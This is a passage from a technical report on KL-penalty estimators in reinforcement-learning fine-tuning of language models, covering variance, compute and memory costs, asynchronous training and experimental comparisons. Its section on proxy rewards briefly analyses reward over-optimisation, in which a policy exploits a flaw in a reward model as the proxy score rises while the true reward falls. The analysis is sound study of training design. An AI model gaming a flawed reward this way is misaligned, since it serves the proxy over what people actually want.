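The dual solution shows which baseline to aim for near the end of training. At the target policy, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - V^*(x)$, so the penalised reward equals $V^*(x)$ for every response. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.2$:

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Reward − 0.2 × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.247 | 0.249 |
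| B | 0.5 | 1.253 | 0.249 |
| C | 1 | 3.753 | 0.249 |

At the target policy, using $V^*(x)$ as the baseline makes every coefficient zero, so each sample's gradient is zero, not only the average. The formula for $b^*$ also gives $V^*(x)$ there, whatever the weights. This benefit does not require estimating the log-partition function, because the leave-one-out mean of the penalised reward also equals $V^*(x)$ at the target policy, even with only two responses. Away from the target, the coefficient with $V^*(x)$ as the baseline is $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi^*)$, so the noise fades as the policy approaches $\pi^*$.

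A baseline for the reward alone does not have this property. At the target policy, the mean reward is 0.584. Subtracting it from the reward and then adding the penalty separately gives every response a coefficient of $0.249 - 0.584 \approx -0.334$, which is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The average gradient is still zero, but each update lowers the probability of whichever response the policy sampled. The baseline makes the noise worse here, because the coefficient without it is only 0.249.

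This may be one reason why the policies in Tang and Munos's 100-response experiment stopped some distance from $\pi^*$, and further away with fewer samples. Their reward term had a leave-one-out baseline, but the plain version of their KL term had none. They point out that the KL divergence is a near-optimal baseline for the KL term, and that the leave-one-out mean of the log-ratios approximates it. Adding this baseline reduced the gradient error only slightly in the small problem, but it clearly sped up learning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the two models start far apart.

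The cumulative estimate usually reduces the noise by leaving out earlier log-ratios, but near the target policy it can add noise unless the baseline varies with the prefix. At the target policy, the penalised reward that remains after a prefix equals the soft value of that prefix. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.5$, this value is 0.477 at the start and 0.717 after the token a. Subtracting 0.477 from the remaining reward at both positions therefore leaves a coefficient of 0.240 on the second token, whereas subtracting it from the full penalised reward leaves zero at both. Tang and Munos note that useful baselines that vary with the prefix are difficult to compute.

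### Replacing log-ratios with exact next-token divergences

The usual estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ adds up the log-ratios $\ell_t$ of the sampled tokens. But at every prefix the model also computes probabilities for all the tokens it did not pick. Amini and colleagues use these to replace each log-ratio with its exact average:

$$\sum_t \ell_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t K(s_t),\qquad K(s) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

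Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation. By the chain rule, the new sum has the same average as the old one, and it can never be negative. The prefixes still come from a sampled response, so some noise remains. For a single token, the argument for lower variance is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_t) = \mathrm{Var}\big(K(s_t)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell_t\,|\,s_t)\big].$$

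The second term, which comes from the random choice of token, disappears.

They extend the method to the gradient:

$$\sum_t\Big[\nabla K(s_t) + K(s_t)\sum_{u<t}\nabla\log\pi(y_u|s_u)\Big].$$

The first term is the exact local gradient. The second accounts for how earlier tokens led to the prefix.

They tested the method on GPT-2, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. For each of 512 prompts, they drew 4,000 responses from the fine-tuned model, whose KL divergence from the original averaged 6.76. Averaged over prompts, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The variance fell by about half or more, and doubling the number of responses would have halved it. The $k_3$ estimate was much worse. It averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ is occasionally extremely large and causes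 numerical errors.

They then used each method to estimate the KL gradient during training. Over five runs, the final reward and KL varied widely when they used sampled log-ratios, and much less when they used exact next-token divergences. They also trained 18 models with each method, using values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Models trained with exact divergences made up 76% of this group, and 95% of those in it with a KL below 5.

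Amini and colleagues state that, over a whole response, summing the exact per-token divergences never gives a higher variance than summing the log-ratios, but this is not true of every pair of models. Suppose the reference model picks two tokens uniformly at random from a and b, and the policy is the reference model conditioned on not writing ba. The other three responses each have a probability of one third, so the summed log-ratio is always $\log(4/3) \approx 0.288$ and its variance is zero. The sum of exact divergences is 0.057 if the response starts with a and 0.750 if it starts with b. Its average is also 0.288, but its standard deviation is 0.33. The per-token argument overlooks the covariance between tokens. In this example, a below-average log-ratio at the first token is always offset by a high one at the second, and averaging each token separately removes this cancellation.

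This exception matters because its policy is the target policy for a right-or-wrong reward as $\beta$ approaches zero. The same cancellation makes $V^*(x)$ a perfect baseline. In the earlier two-token example, where only aa earns a reward, the penalised reward at the target policy is 0.477 for every response. Replacing the log-ratios with exact divergences changes it to 0.734 for aa, −0.266 for ab, and −0.102 for ba and bb, because the noise in the log-ratios had offset the noise in the reward. Exact divergences are therefore most useful when the two sources of noise do not offset each other, for example while the policy is still far from its target.

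### Cheaper approximations of the next-token divergence

Computing the exact next-token divergence requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Zhang analyses three substitutes that need less data. He derives them for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{samp}}\|\pi)$, but the same reasoning applies to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

The first method averages the log-ratio over $M$ extra sampled tokens, as in the earlier discussion of the squared residual. The gradient stays unbiased if these samples are independent of whatever multiplies them, and the average has $1/M$ times the variance of a single log-ratio.

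The second keeps the $K$ most likely tokens and merges all the others into one category, the tail. By the chain rule, the result is too low by exactly

$$\pi(\text{tail}|s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s,\text{tail})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s,\text{tail})\big).$$

This is small when the top tokens hold nearly all the probability, but the penalty no longer restrains how the policy distributes probability within the tail.

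The third is the two-category version that Song and colleagues used, in which the categories are the sampled token and all other tokens. It needs no extra data but is the least accurate.

In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) remove the bias of the top-$K$ approach by sampling from the tail instead of merging it. They calculate the terms for the top tokens exactly, draw one token from the tail, and multiply its log-ratio by the tail's total probability. To compare the methods, suppose the possible next tokens are A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

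| Estimate at one prefix | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact divergence | 0.666 | 0 |
| Log-ratio of the sampled token | 0.666 | 1.40 |
| Mean log-ratio of four extra tokens | 0.666 | 0.70 |
| A exact, B and C merged | 0.511 | 0 |
| Sampled token against all others | 0.394 | 0.15 |
| A exact, plus one token from the tail | 0.666 | 0.44 |

Again, an estimate with an unbiased value can have a biased gradient. Differentiating $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives $\nabla\pi\,(\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+1)$. Over the whole vocabulary, the terms from the $+1$ cancel because the probabilities sum to one. In the top-$K$ estimate, the exact part contains these terms but the sampled part does not, which leaves the gradient of the top tokens' total probability. Zhang and Ba subtract a correction whose value is zero and whose gradient is this leftover term. Without the correction,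 the penalty also pushes probability from the top tokens to the tail. In the example, the derivative of the penalty with respect to A's logit would be −0.377 instead of −0.627.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained to answer questions with a search engine, and its accuracy was averaged over seven datasets. An exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters replaced the fixed reference model, so the target policy moves during training. The top-$K$ rows use 32 tokens.

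| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a fixed reference model | 31.2% |
| Moving reference model, $k_3$ loss | 34.8% |
| Moving reference model, top-K KL(π‖π_ref) | 36.4% |
| The same, with the leftover term kept | 42.5% |
| Moving reference model, top-K KL(π_ref‖π) | 42.3% |

The clearest test of the effect of noise compares the $k_3$ loss with the top-$K$ estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which have the same average gradient at each prefix when responses are fresh. Accuracy was 34.8% with the $k_3$ loss and 42.3% with the top-$K$ estimate. The direction of the divergence and the leftover term mattered about as much as noise, since the unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reached only 36.4%.

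Sampling a tail token added almost nothing for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, and dropping it gave 42.2%. In a small synthetic problem, Zhang and Ba also found that the truncated sum has lower error than the unbiased estimate for small batches, but higher error once the batch is large enough for bias to outweigh noise.

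## What do the estimators cost to run?

Generating responses usually takes most of the time in a training run. An estimator that does much more arithmetic can therefore still save time if it needs fewer responses, but one that requires several responses to each prompt can be slow to run.

### Where the time goes

With a KL penalty, a training step has four parts: generating responses, scoring them, computing the reference model's probabilities for their tokens, and updating the policy. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), generation is the bottleneck because the policy must write tokens one at a time, so the number of sequential steps grows with response length. The other parts start from finished text and process all its tokens in parallel.

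*Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured GRPO training of three production models on Nvidia H800 graphics processors (GPUs). The last column shows the time spent copying the new parameters to the machines that generate text.

| Model | Size | GPUs | Average response | Generation | Training | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 146 GB | 128 | 7,615 tokens | 63% | 31% | 6% |
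| Moonlight | 32 GB | 32 | 22,386 tokens | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 TB | 256 | 38,959 tokens | 87% | 10% | 3% |

Generation takes a larger share of the time when responses are longer. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for 32-billion-parameter models. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, generation took 91% of the time on mathematics and 84% on code. With a limit of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%.

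*DistFlow* (2025) reports the reference model's running time separately, which these figures do not. It timed a GRPO step on school mathematics problems with 32 GPUs, a length setting of 8,192 tokens and eight responses per prompt. The step took 92 seconds, including 29 seconds for generation, 33 for the policy update, 6.5 for the reference model and a quarter of a second for checking the answers. A KL penalty that uses only the sampled tokens therefore accounted for about 7% of the step's time.

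Scoring is much slower when another language model judges the responses. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a step with a batch size of 64 took 40 seconds for generation, 60 for judging and 15 for the update. If the judge starts scoring each response as soon as that response is complete, generation and judging overlap, and the step takes about $60 + 15 = 75$ seconds instead of 115.

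### What each method needs

The next table compares the main methods in this report. A learned reward adds a reward model to every row except DPO.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Models besides the policy | Extra passes | Numbers stored per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, k1 in the reward | 1 | Reference, critic | Reference; critic, forward and backward | 3 |
| GRPO or RLOO with a sampled KL | 2 or more, often 8 to 16 | Reference | Reference | 2 |
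| GRPO with β = 0 | 2 or more, often 8 to 16 | None | None | 1 |
| DPO | 2, from existing data | Reference | Reference, once before training | None, only one sum per response |
| A*-PO | 1, plus 8 before training | Reference | Reference | None, only one sum per response |
| Mean-reward regression | A group | None | None | 1 |
| Zhang's one-response residual | 1 | None | None | 1, plus 2 for each extra token drawn |

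The last two methods penalise distance from the sampler. As Zhang notes, they need no separate reference pass if the system correctly records the sampler's log-probabilities during generation.

The critic needs more computing resources than any other addition. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that it essentially doubles the memory needed for training. *ReDiPPO* (2026) measured training time for two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and found that adding a critic lengthened it by 27% for the model that gives shorter answers and by 21% for the one that reasons at length. Most of the extra time went on updating the critic, and the rest on computing its predictions. Without a critic, the same time would allow 21% to 27% more responses, which would reduce the variance of the gradient by 17% to 21%, so a critic is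 worth running only if it reduces the variance by more than that.

### Storing next-token probabilities

An exact next-token KL divergence uses the whole vocabulary, which in Llama 3, for example, has 128,256 tokens. At two bytes per probability, one model's distributions for a response of 8,000 tokens take up

$$128{,}256 \times 2 \times 8{,}000 \approx 2.05 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or about 2.05 GB. The table compares this with the cheaper records described earlier, assuming four bytes for each log-probability and four for each token's identity number. The last column is for 8,192 responses, the batch of 512 prompts with 16 responses each that Xu and colleagues used for mean-reward regression.

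| Stored at each position | One response | 8,192 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sampled token | 0.03 MB | 0.26 GB |
| Four extra sampled tokens | 0.26 MB | 2.1 GB |
| 32 most likely tokens | 2.0 MB | 17 GB |
| 128 most likely tokens | 8.2 MB | 67 GB |
| Whole vocabulary | 2,052 MB | 16,800 GB |

Zhang and Ba say that they use a top-$K$ estimate because of this memory requirement, and that typical vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. However, in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used the exact sum to train an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model, and they describe the sum's computational overhead as negligible.

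Both statements can be right, because one concerns memory and the other computation. A model must compute logits for the whole vocabulary to find the probability of a single token. If the policy and the reference model process the same text side by side, both sets of logits are available, and the program can sum the KL divergence a few positions at a time, discarding the reference model's logits as it goes. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a forward pass takes roughly 16 billion operations per token, while the sum takes fewer than a million. Software that runs the reference model in a separate stage would have to store that model's full distributions between stages.

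The sampler's distribution is harder to obtain because it comes from a separate program that usually runs an older copy of the policy. The system must either store and transfer the whole distribution or keep the old parameters and run the model again. A second run in the training software would not reproduce the sampler's probabilities exactly. The extra sampled tokens and the top-$K$ lists are therefore most useful for penalties relative to the sampler.

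### Waiting for the longest response

Responses in a batch vary greatly in length, and a synchronous system can't finish a training step until the last response is complete. Qin and colleagues found that the last 10% of responses to finish could take up to half the generation time. In one step of the Qwen2-VL-72B run, the copies of the model that generate text were idle for 1,580 seconds on average, or 37% of the time. In a run on 64 GPUs, He and colleagues found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

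Groups add another delay, because a response can't be compared with the group mean until the whole group is finished. This matters most for agents, whose episodes can last several minutes. If episode durations are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, the slowest of eight episodes takes 13.6 minutes on average, and the slowest of 16 takes 16.9. In practice, responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, which shortens the wait within a group. But it also gives some machines far more work than others if the system sends each group to one machine.

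Asynchronous systems generate new responses while the trainer updates the policy. A step then takes as long as the slower activity instead of the sum of both, so the speed can at most double. If generation takes 87% of the time, as for Kimi K2, overlapping everything else with it gives a speed-up of only 1.15. In *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), asynchronous GRPO steps took 266 seconds, 264 of them for generation, and the longest response accounted for nearly all of that time. At 102 tokens per second, for example, a response of 16,000 tokens takes 157 seconds, however many GPUs are available for the other responses.

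Larger savings come from filling the idle time. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) passes each response to the trainer as soon as it is complete, and reports speed-ups of more than twofold. He et al. overlap generation with training, balance long and short responses across machines, and use each prompt's previous responses as drafts that the current model checks several tokens at a time. Their system was up to 2.6 times as fast as existing ones, and they report no loss of accuracy.

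*SPEC-RL* (2025) describes a synchronous method that also reuses earlier responses. With GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base, the method made generation 2.51 times as fast over 90 steps, and the final average score on seven benchmarks was 68.5%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary generation. Only generation speeds up, so if it takes 84% of a step, the whole step becomes about twice as fast.

Asynchronous training is not always this safe, because the trainer learns from responses generated by older versions of the policy. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, but it became stable when they ignored tokens whose probabilities had changed too much. Short responses also finish first, so they can be over-represented in early batches.

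### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

If each update uses $B$ responses, a developer can sample one response to each of $B$ prompts or several responses to each of fewer prompts. Let $G$ be the number of responses per prompt and $b$ the variance of the true gradient between prompts. Let $w$ be the variance added by sampling one response when the baseline is the prompt's exact mean reward. The variance of the averaged gradient is then $(Gb + w)/B$, which is smallest at $G = 1$. More prompts are better because a prompt's gradient differs from the average over prompts, and sampling more responses to the same prompt doesn't reduce that difference.

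If the baseline has to come from the group, its own error matters too. With the leave-one-out mean, and if the size of the score is roughly unrelated to the reward, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(Gb + \frac{G}{G-1}\,w\Big), \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad G = 1 + \sqrt{w/b}.$$

If $w$ is 49 times $b$, the best group size is eight. Groups of four or 16 raise the variance by less than 10%, but pairs raise it by 56%. Using one response per prompt with an exact baseline would lower the variance by 22% compared with groups of eight. A critic that predicted each prompt's mean reward perfectly would achieve this reduction, which would only just make up for the critic's running time. A critic's predictions can also vary along the response, which may reduce the variance further.

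*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO and GRPO at matched batch sizes. PPO used a critic and one response per prompt, while GRPO used groups of up to 16 responses. At a batch size of 4,096, these group sizes were at or near the best for each method, judged by how closely the estimated gradient matched the direction of the true gradient.

Researchers compared PPO and GRPO by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. PPO generally did better with small batches. At 256 responses per batch, GRPO matched a version of PPO that relied lightly on the critic's predictions, and at 1,024 it outperformed a version that relied on them heavily. For a 4-billion-parameter agent that worked in a computer terminal, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch tested. Once it matched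 PPO, GRPO needed less computation for comparable performance. The agent results come from one training run per setting. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers had pretrained the critic and showed it the reference answer and a solution, advantages that an ordinary critic lacks.

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover with an approximation for the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients:

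$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine once noise has averaged out, and $\nu$ is the noise-to-signal ratio from the previous section. A critic reduces $\nu$, but its errors can also reduce $c$, and a larger batch can't correct those errors. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 256 responses, the cosines are 0.36 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 16,384, they are 0.78 and 0.90. The cosines are equal at about 4,300 responses.

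Hou and colleagues compared two ways of dividing a batch of 128 responses. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to solve mathematics problems using Python. All runs were asynchronous. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two competition-style tests.

| Prompts × responses | Baseline | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 80.4 | 53.3 |
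| 16 × 8 | Group mean | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| 128 × 1 | Critic | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| 128 × 1 | Mean of the prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Using 128 prompts with a critic gave the best results, but the gain over groups may come from the critic rather than the number of prompts. When a running mean of past rewards replaced the critic, the model scored about the same as before training. Spreading the budget over more prompts therefore helped only with a good baseline from outside the group.

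## How much does the estimator matter in practice?

The k1, k2 and k3 estimates use the same two log-probabilities for each token, so switching between them adds almost no computation to a training run. The effect on the trained model ranges from negligible to complete collapse, depending mainly on how far the policy moves from the reference model and whether the software computes the penalty's gradient correctly.

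### Close to the reference model and far from it

Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, with a reward for matching the correct answer. They used four responses per gradient estimate. They plotted the training reward against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which shows how much reward each method gets at a given distance from the reference model. The k1 loss got the least reward at every $\beta$, as expected from a penalty whose average gradient is zero. The correct gradient and the k3 loss traced similar curves at $\beta = 0.001$ and at other values.

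The coefficients on the score explain why. If the policy raises a token's probability by 10%, the correct coefficient is 0.095 and the k3 loss gives 0.091. If the probability doubles, they are 0.69 and 0.50, and if it rises twentyfold, 3.0 and 0.95. A long response can have a sizeable KL even if no single token's probability changes much. For example, a KL of 10 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens corresponds to a typical log-ratio of about 0.14 per token, where the two coefficients differ by only 7%. The penalty was also tiny: at $\beta = 0.001$, a KL of 10 lowers the objective by 0.01, the same as one wrong answer in a hundred.

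Their second experiment started far from the reference model. They trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the 8B model's own responses, with the 70B model as the reference and no other reward. The KL fell steadily with the correct coefficient at each token, but barely fell with the k3 loss. Including each token's effect on later ones reduced the KL faster still. Tang and Munos suspect that the choice of estimator could also matter in long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy moves much further than it did on MATH, but they did not test this.

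### Stability and accuracy with fresh responses

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with k1 or k3, either in the reward or as a loss. They used five responses per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline and $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$.

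The results for k1 as a loss are less consistent. In theory it should behave like no penalty, plus some noise. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt, and even at $\beta = 0.5$ the training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, however, Llama became unstable at $\beta$ = 0.05, 0.3 and 1, but not at 0.1. The noise is proportional to $\beta$ and should do the least harm at 0.05, so chance probably explains part of the pattern.

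Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the models had not trained on. The version with k1 in the reward did better on all the tests. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gain over the k3 loss was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences. With Llama, the gain was 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Only the Qwen results therefore support the idea that a correct gradient is especially helpful outside the training domain.

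These gains are hard to interpret because the same $\beta$ does not constrain the policy equally under both estimators. Lower values of $\beta$ gave better scores in these runs, so an estimator could score better just by constraining the policy less. The measured distances do not show which penalty is stronger. Shah and colleagues found that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ stayed lower with the k3 loss than with k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues found that the k2 loss kept the policy's log-probabilities closer to the reference model's than the k3 loss did. Both results fit the theory, since each method reduced the divergence whose gradient it follows. Comparing estimators at equal KL avoids this problem. Tang and Munos did this and found little difference, but they measured only training reward.

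The comparison also changes more than the estimator, because k1 in the reward makes each token's gradient include the penalties on later tokens, which a token-by-token k3 loss omits. A token-by-token k2 loss would separate the two effects, but Shah and colleagues left k2 out. Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 as losses and found that rewards and response lengths varied less with k2. Both losses gave lower rewards than training without a penalty.

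Shah and colleagues also found that the k3 estimate does no harm when the gradient is complete. They trained Qwen for 150 steps at $\beta = 0.1$ with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the part of the gradient that the loss alone omits. This version did best in the sciences, k1 in the reward did best in mathematics, and both beat k3 in the loss alone.

### When the responses are old

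In asynchronous training, the penalty can determine whether a run is stable. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 16 responses per prompt and $\beta = 0.005$. They set the asynchrony level, roughly the number of updates by which the copy generating responses may lag behind the model being trained, to 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable when they used no penalty, k1 as a loss, or k3 in the reward. It was stable when they used k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, although neither gradient is correct for old responses. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at an asynchrony level of 10, and k1 in the reward again had better test scores than k3 as a loss.

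Using k1 as a loss is harmful when the responses come from an older copy of the policy. Its average gradient is the mean score, which is zero only when the responses are sampled from the current policy. With older responses, the loss pushes the policy away from the copy that produced them, as an intercept that is too high does in log-ratio regression. Liu and colleagues may have seen no harm from this loss because they used only fresh responses.

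### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. The probability of a response is therefore not a product of next-token probabilities, and computing it exactly is impractical. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) treats the complete response as one action and replaces $\log\pi(y|x)$ with a lower bound. It estimates the bound by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model predicts the hidden tokens, using two random maskings per estimate.

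In a comparison of the k1, k2 and k3 losses on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct with six responses per prompt, only k2 trained stably. With k3, the reward stayed low and the gradient had occasional enormous spikes. With k1, the reward rose at first and then collapsed to zero.

The k3 loss fails because it exponentiates the difference between the two models' bounds for the whole response. If the reference model's bound is higher by 0.05 per token, the difference over 256 tokens is 12.8, so k3 is about 360,000 and k2 is 82. In a left-to-right model, computing k3 at each token and summing would give only 0.33.

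The collapse with k1 has two likely causes. Ou and colleagues make eight updates on each batch, so most updates push the policy away from the copy that generated the responses. The loss can also lower the bound on the responses' likelihood without lowering the likelihood itself, which would explain why the estimated KL fell far below zero, when a true KL cannot be negative. The k2 loss is not exactly correct here either, because it squares a noisy estimate, which causes the same bias as reusing draws in a squared residual. Using the same masks for both models reduces the noise.

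This result may not hold for other methods, even those for diffusion models. When Ou and colleagues replaced k3 with k2 in d1, an earlier method that works token by token, average Sudoku accuracy rose from 22.2% to 22.7%. Their own method reached 86.0%. Their paper gives two formulas for k3, one with the ratio inverted, so it is unclear which one they tested.

### The case for dropping the penalty

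DAPO, a widely used 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, has no KL penalty. Shah and colleagues report two arguments for omitting it, that the policy should be free to explore far from the reference model and that removing the reference model saves memory. They note that Prime-RL, the library they used for asynchronous training, also seems to have removed its KL loss.

Their own results partly support this. When they trained Qwen3-4B on fresh responses to predict the inputs or outputs of code snippets, it did better without a penalty than with any of the four versions at $\beta = 0.1$. The Sudoku runs suggest why a strong penalty could hinder learning. After about 2,500 steps, the reward and the KL from the reference model rose sharply together, apparently because the model had learned the rules.

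Other recipes keep a penalty but update the reference model during training. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, which uses the k2 loss and periodically resets the reference to the current policy, as evidence that a KL penalty can stabilise long runs without limiting performance. Zhang and colleagues also update their reference periodically. They compared their method, RPG, with GRPO and DAPO on mathematics with an 8,000-token context. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 400 training steps, averaged over 32 attempts, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ denotes the periodically updated reference. Both RPG rows use the version that treats the coefficient on the score as a constant.

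| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| RPG with KL(π_old‖π) | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| RPG with KL(π‖π_old) | 57.1 | 50.7 |

RPG beat DAPO by three to six points, so a KL penalty need not hurt reasoning. We can learn little about estimators from the table, because RPG also clips its importance weights differently and uses DAPO's filtering of easy and hard prompts and DAPO's penalty for overlong answers. Reversing the direction of the KL changed the scores by only about two points, up on one test and down on the other.

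A moving reference limits each round of training but not the total distance. If every round reaches its exact optimum, then after $n$ rounds

$$\pi_n(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the target policy for a penalty of $\beta/n$ against the original model $\pi_0$. In the three-response example, five rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.2$. Such a penalty can prevent destructive updates, but given enough rounds it does not keep the policy near the original model.

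### When the reward is only a proxy

That matters if the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. Suppose response C in the example exploits a flaw in the reward model. The proxy reward is still 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C, but the true reward is 0, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the results of training with the correct penalty and with a k3 loss.

| β | Proxy reward, correct penalty | True reward, correct penalty | True reward, k3 loss |
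|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 0.584 | 0.158 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

The reference model's true reward is 0.045. With the correct penalty, as $\beta$ decreases, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.161 at $\beta \approx 0.22$ and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, which is reward over-optimisation. With a k3 loss, the true reward is at most 0.070 for any $\beta$, because the loss's coefficient never exceeds 1. The example favours the correct penalty, because the reference model almost never exploits the flaw.

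The estimator comparisons above do not test this benefit, because their rewards came from checking answers. In an older study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) tested it by training language models against a proxy reward model and judging them with a larger "gold" model that stood in for human preferences. A KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it acted much like stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. In the diabetes simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, a penalty on the joint distribution of states and actions improved patients' health substantially, while a penalty on actions alone did not. These results suggest that a penalty can limit over-optimisation, but that its effect depends on which divergence it uses, and that stopping training early may sometimes work as well.

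GRPO's normalisation can also remove the protection. Liu and colleagues describe four responses that a reward model scores as 0.99999 or 1.00001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of about ±0.87, as if the differences were meaningful. GRPO adds the penalty after this division, so the penalty's weight relative to the original reward falls to about $\beta/87{,}000$. Liu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard deviation, such as 0.1, which would shrink the advantages to ±0.0001.

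### Limits of the experiments

The comparisons use values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1, and several test only one value. Liu and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, and the asynchronous runs used 0.005. A value that suits one estimator may be too large or too small for another, so tuning $\beta$ separately for each estimator could change their ranking.

A penalty may look unnecessary because other training settings already keep the policy close to the reference model. Shah and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for 250 steps in their main comparison. An optimiser such as Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so with such an optimiser no parameter could change by more than about 0.00025 over the run. Clipping also restrains the policy when each batch is used for several updates. Zhang and colleagues found that wider clipping bounds left the reward about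 the same but substantially lowered the policy's entropy.

Shah and colleagues averaged their final test scores over three seeds, which is few for judging differences of a few percent. Stability can also vary from run to run.

Even a comparison at equal KL depends on how researchers measure the KL. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions whose true KL is 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, k1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, while k3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. A plot of reward against a k3 estimate could therefore make a policy look closer to the reference model than it is.

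Most of the tasks were mathematics or puzzles with short answers. The main comparison by Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, whereas the average response in the Kimi K2 training run described earlier had almost 39,000. In longer responses, an early token can affect many more later penalties, so these experiments may understate the harm from a token-by-token loss that ignores those later penalties.
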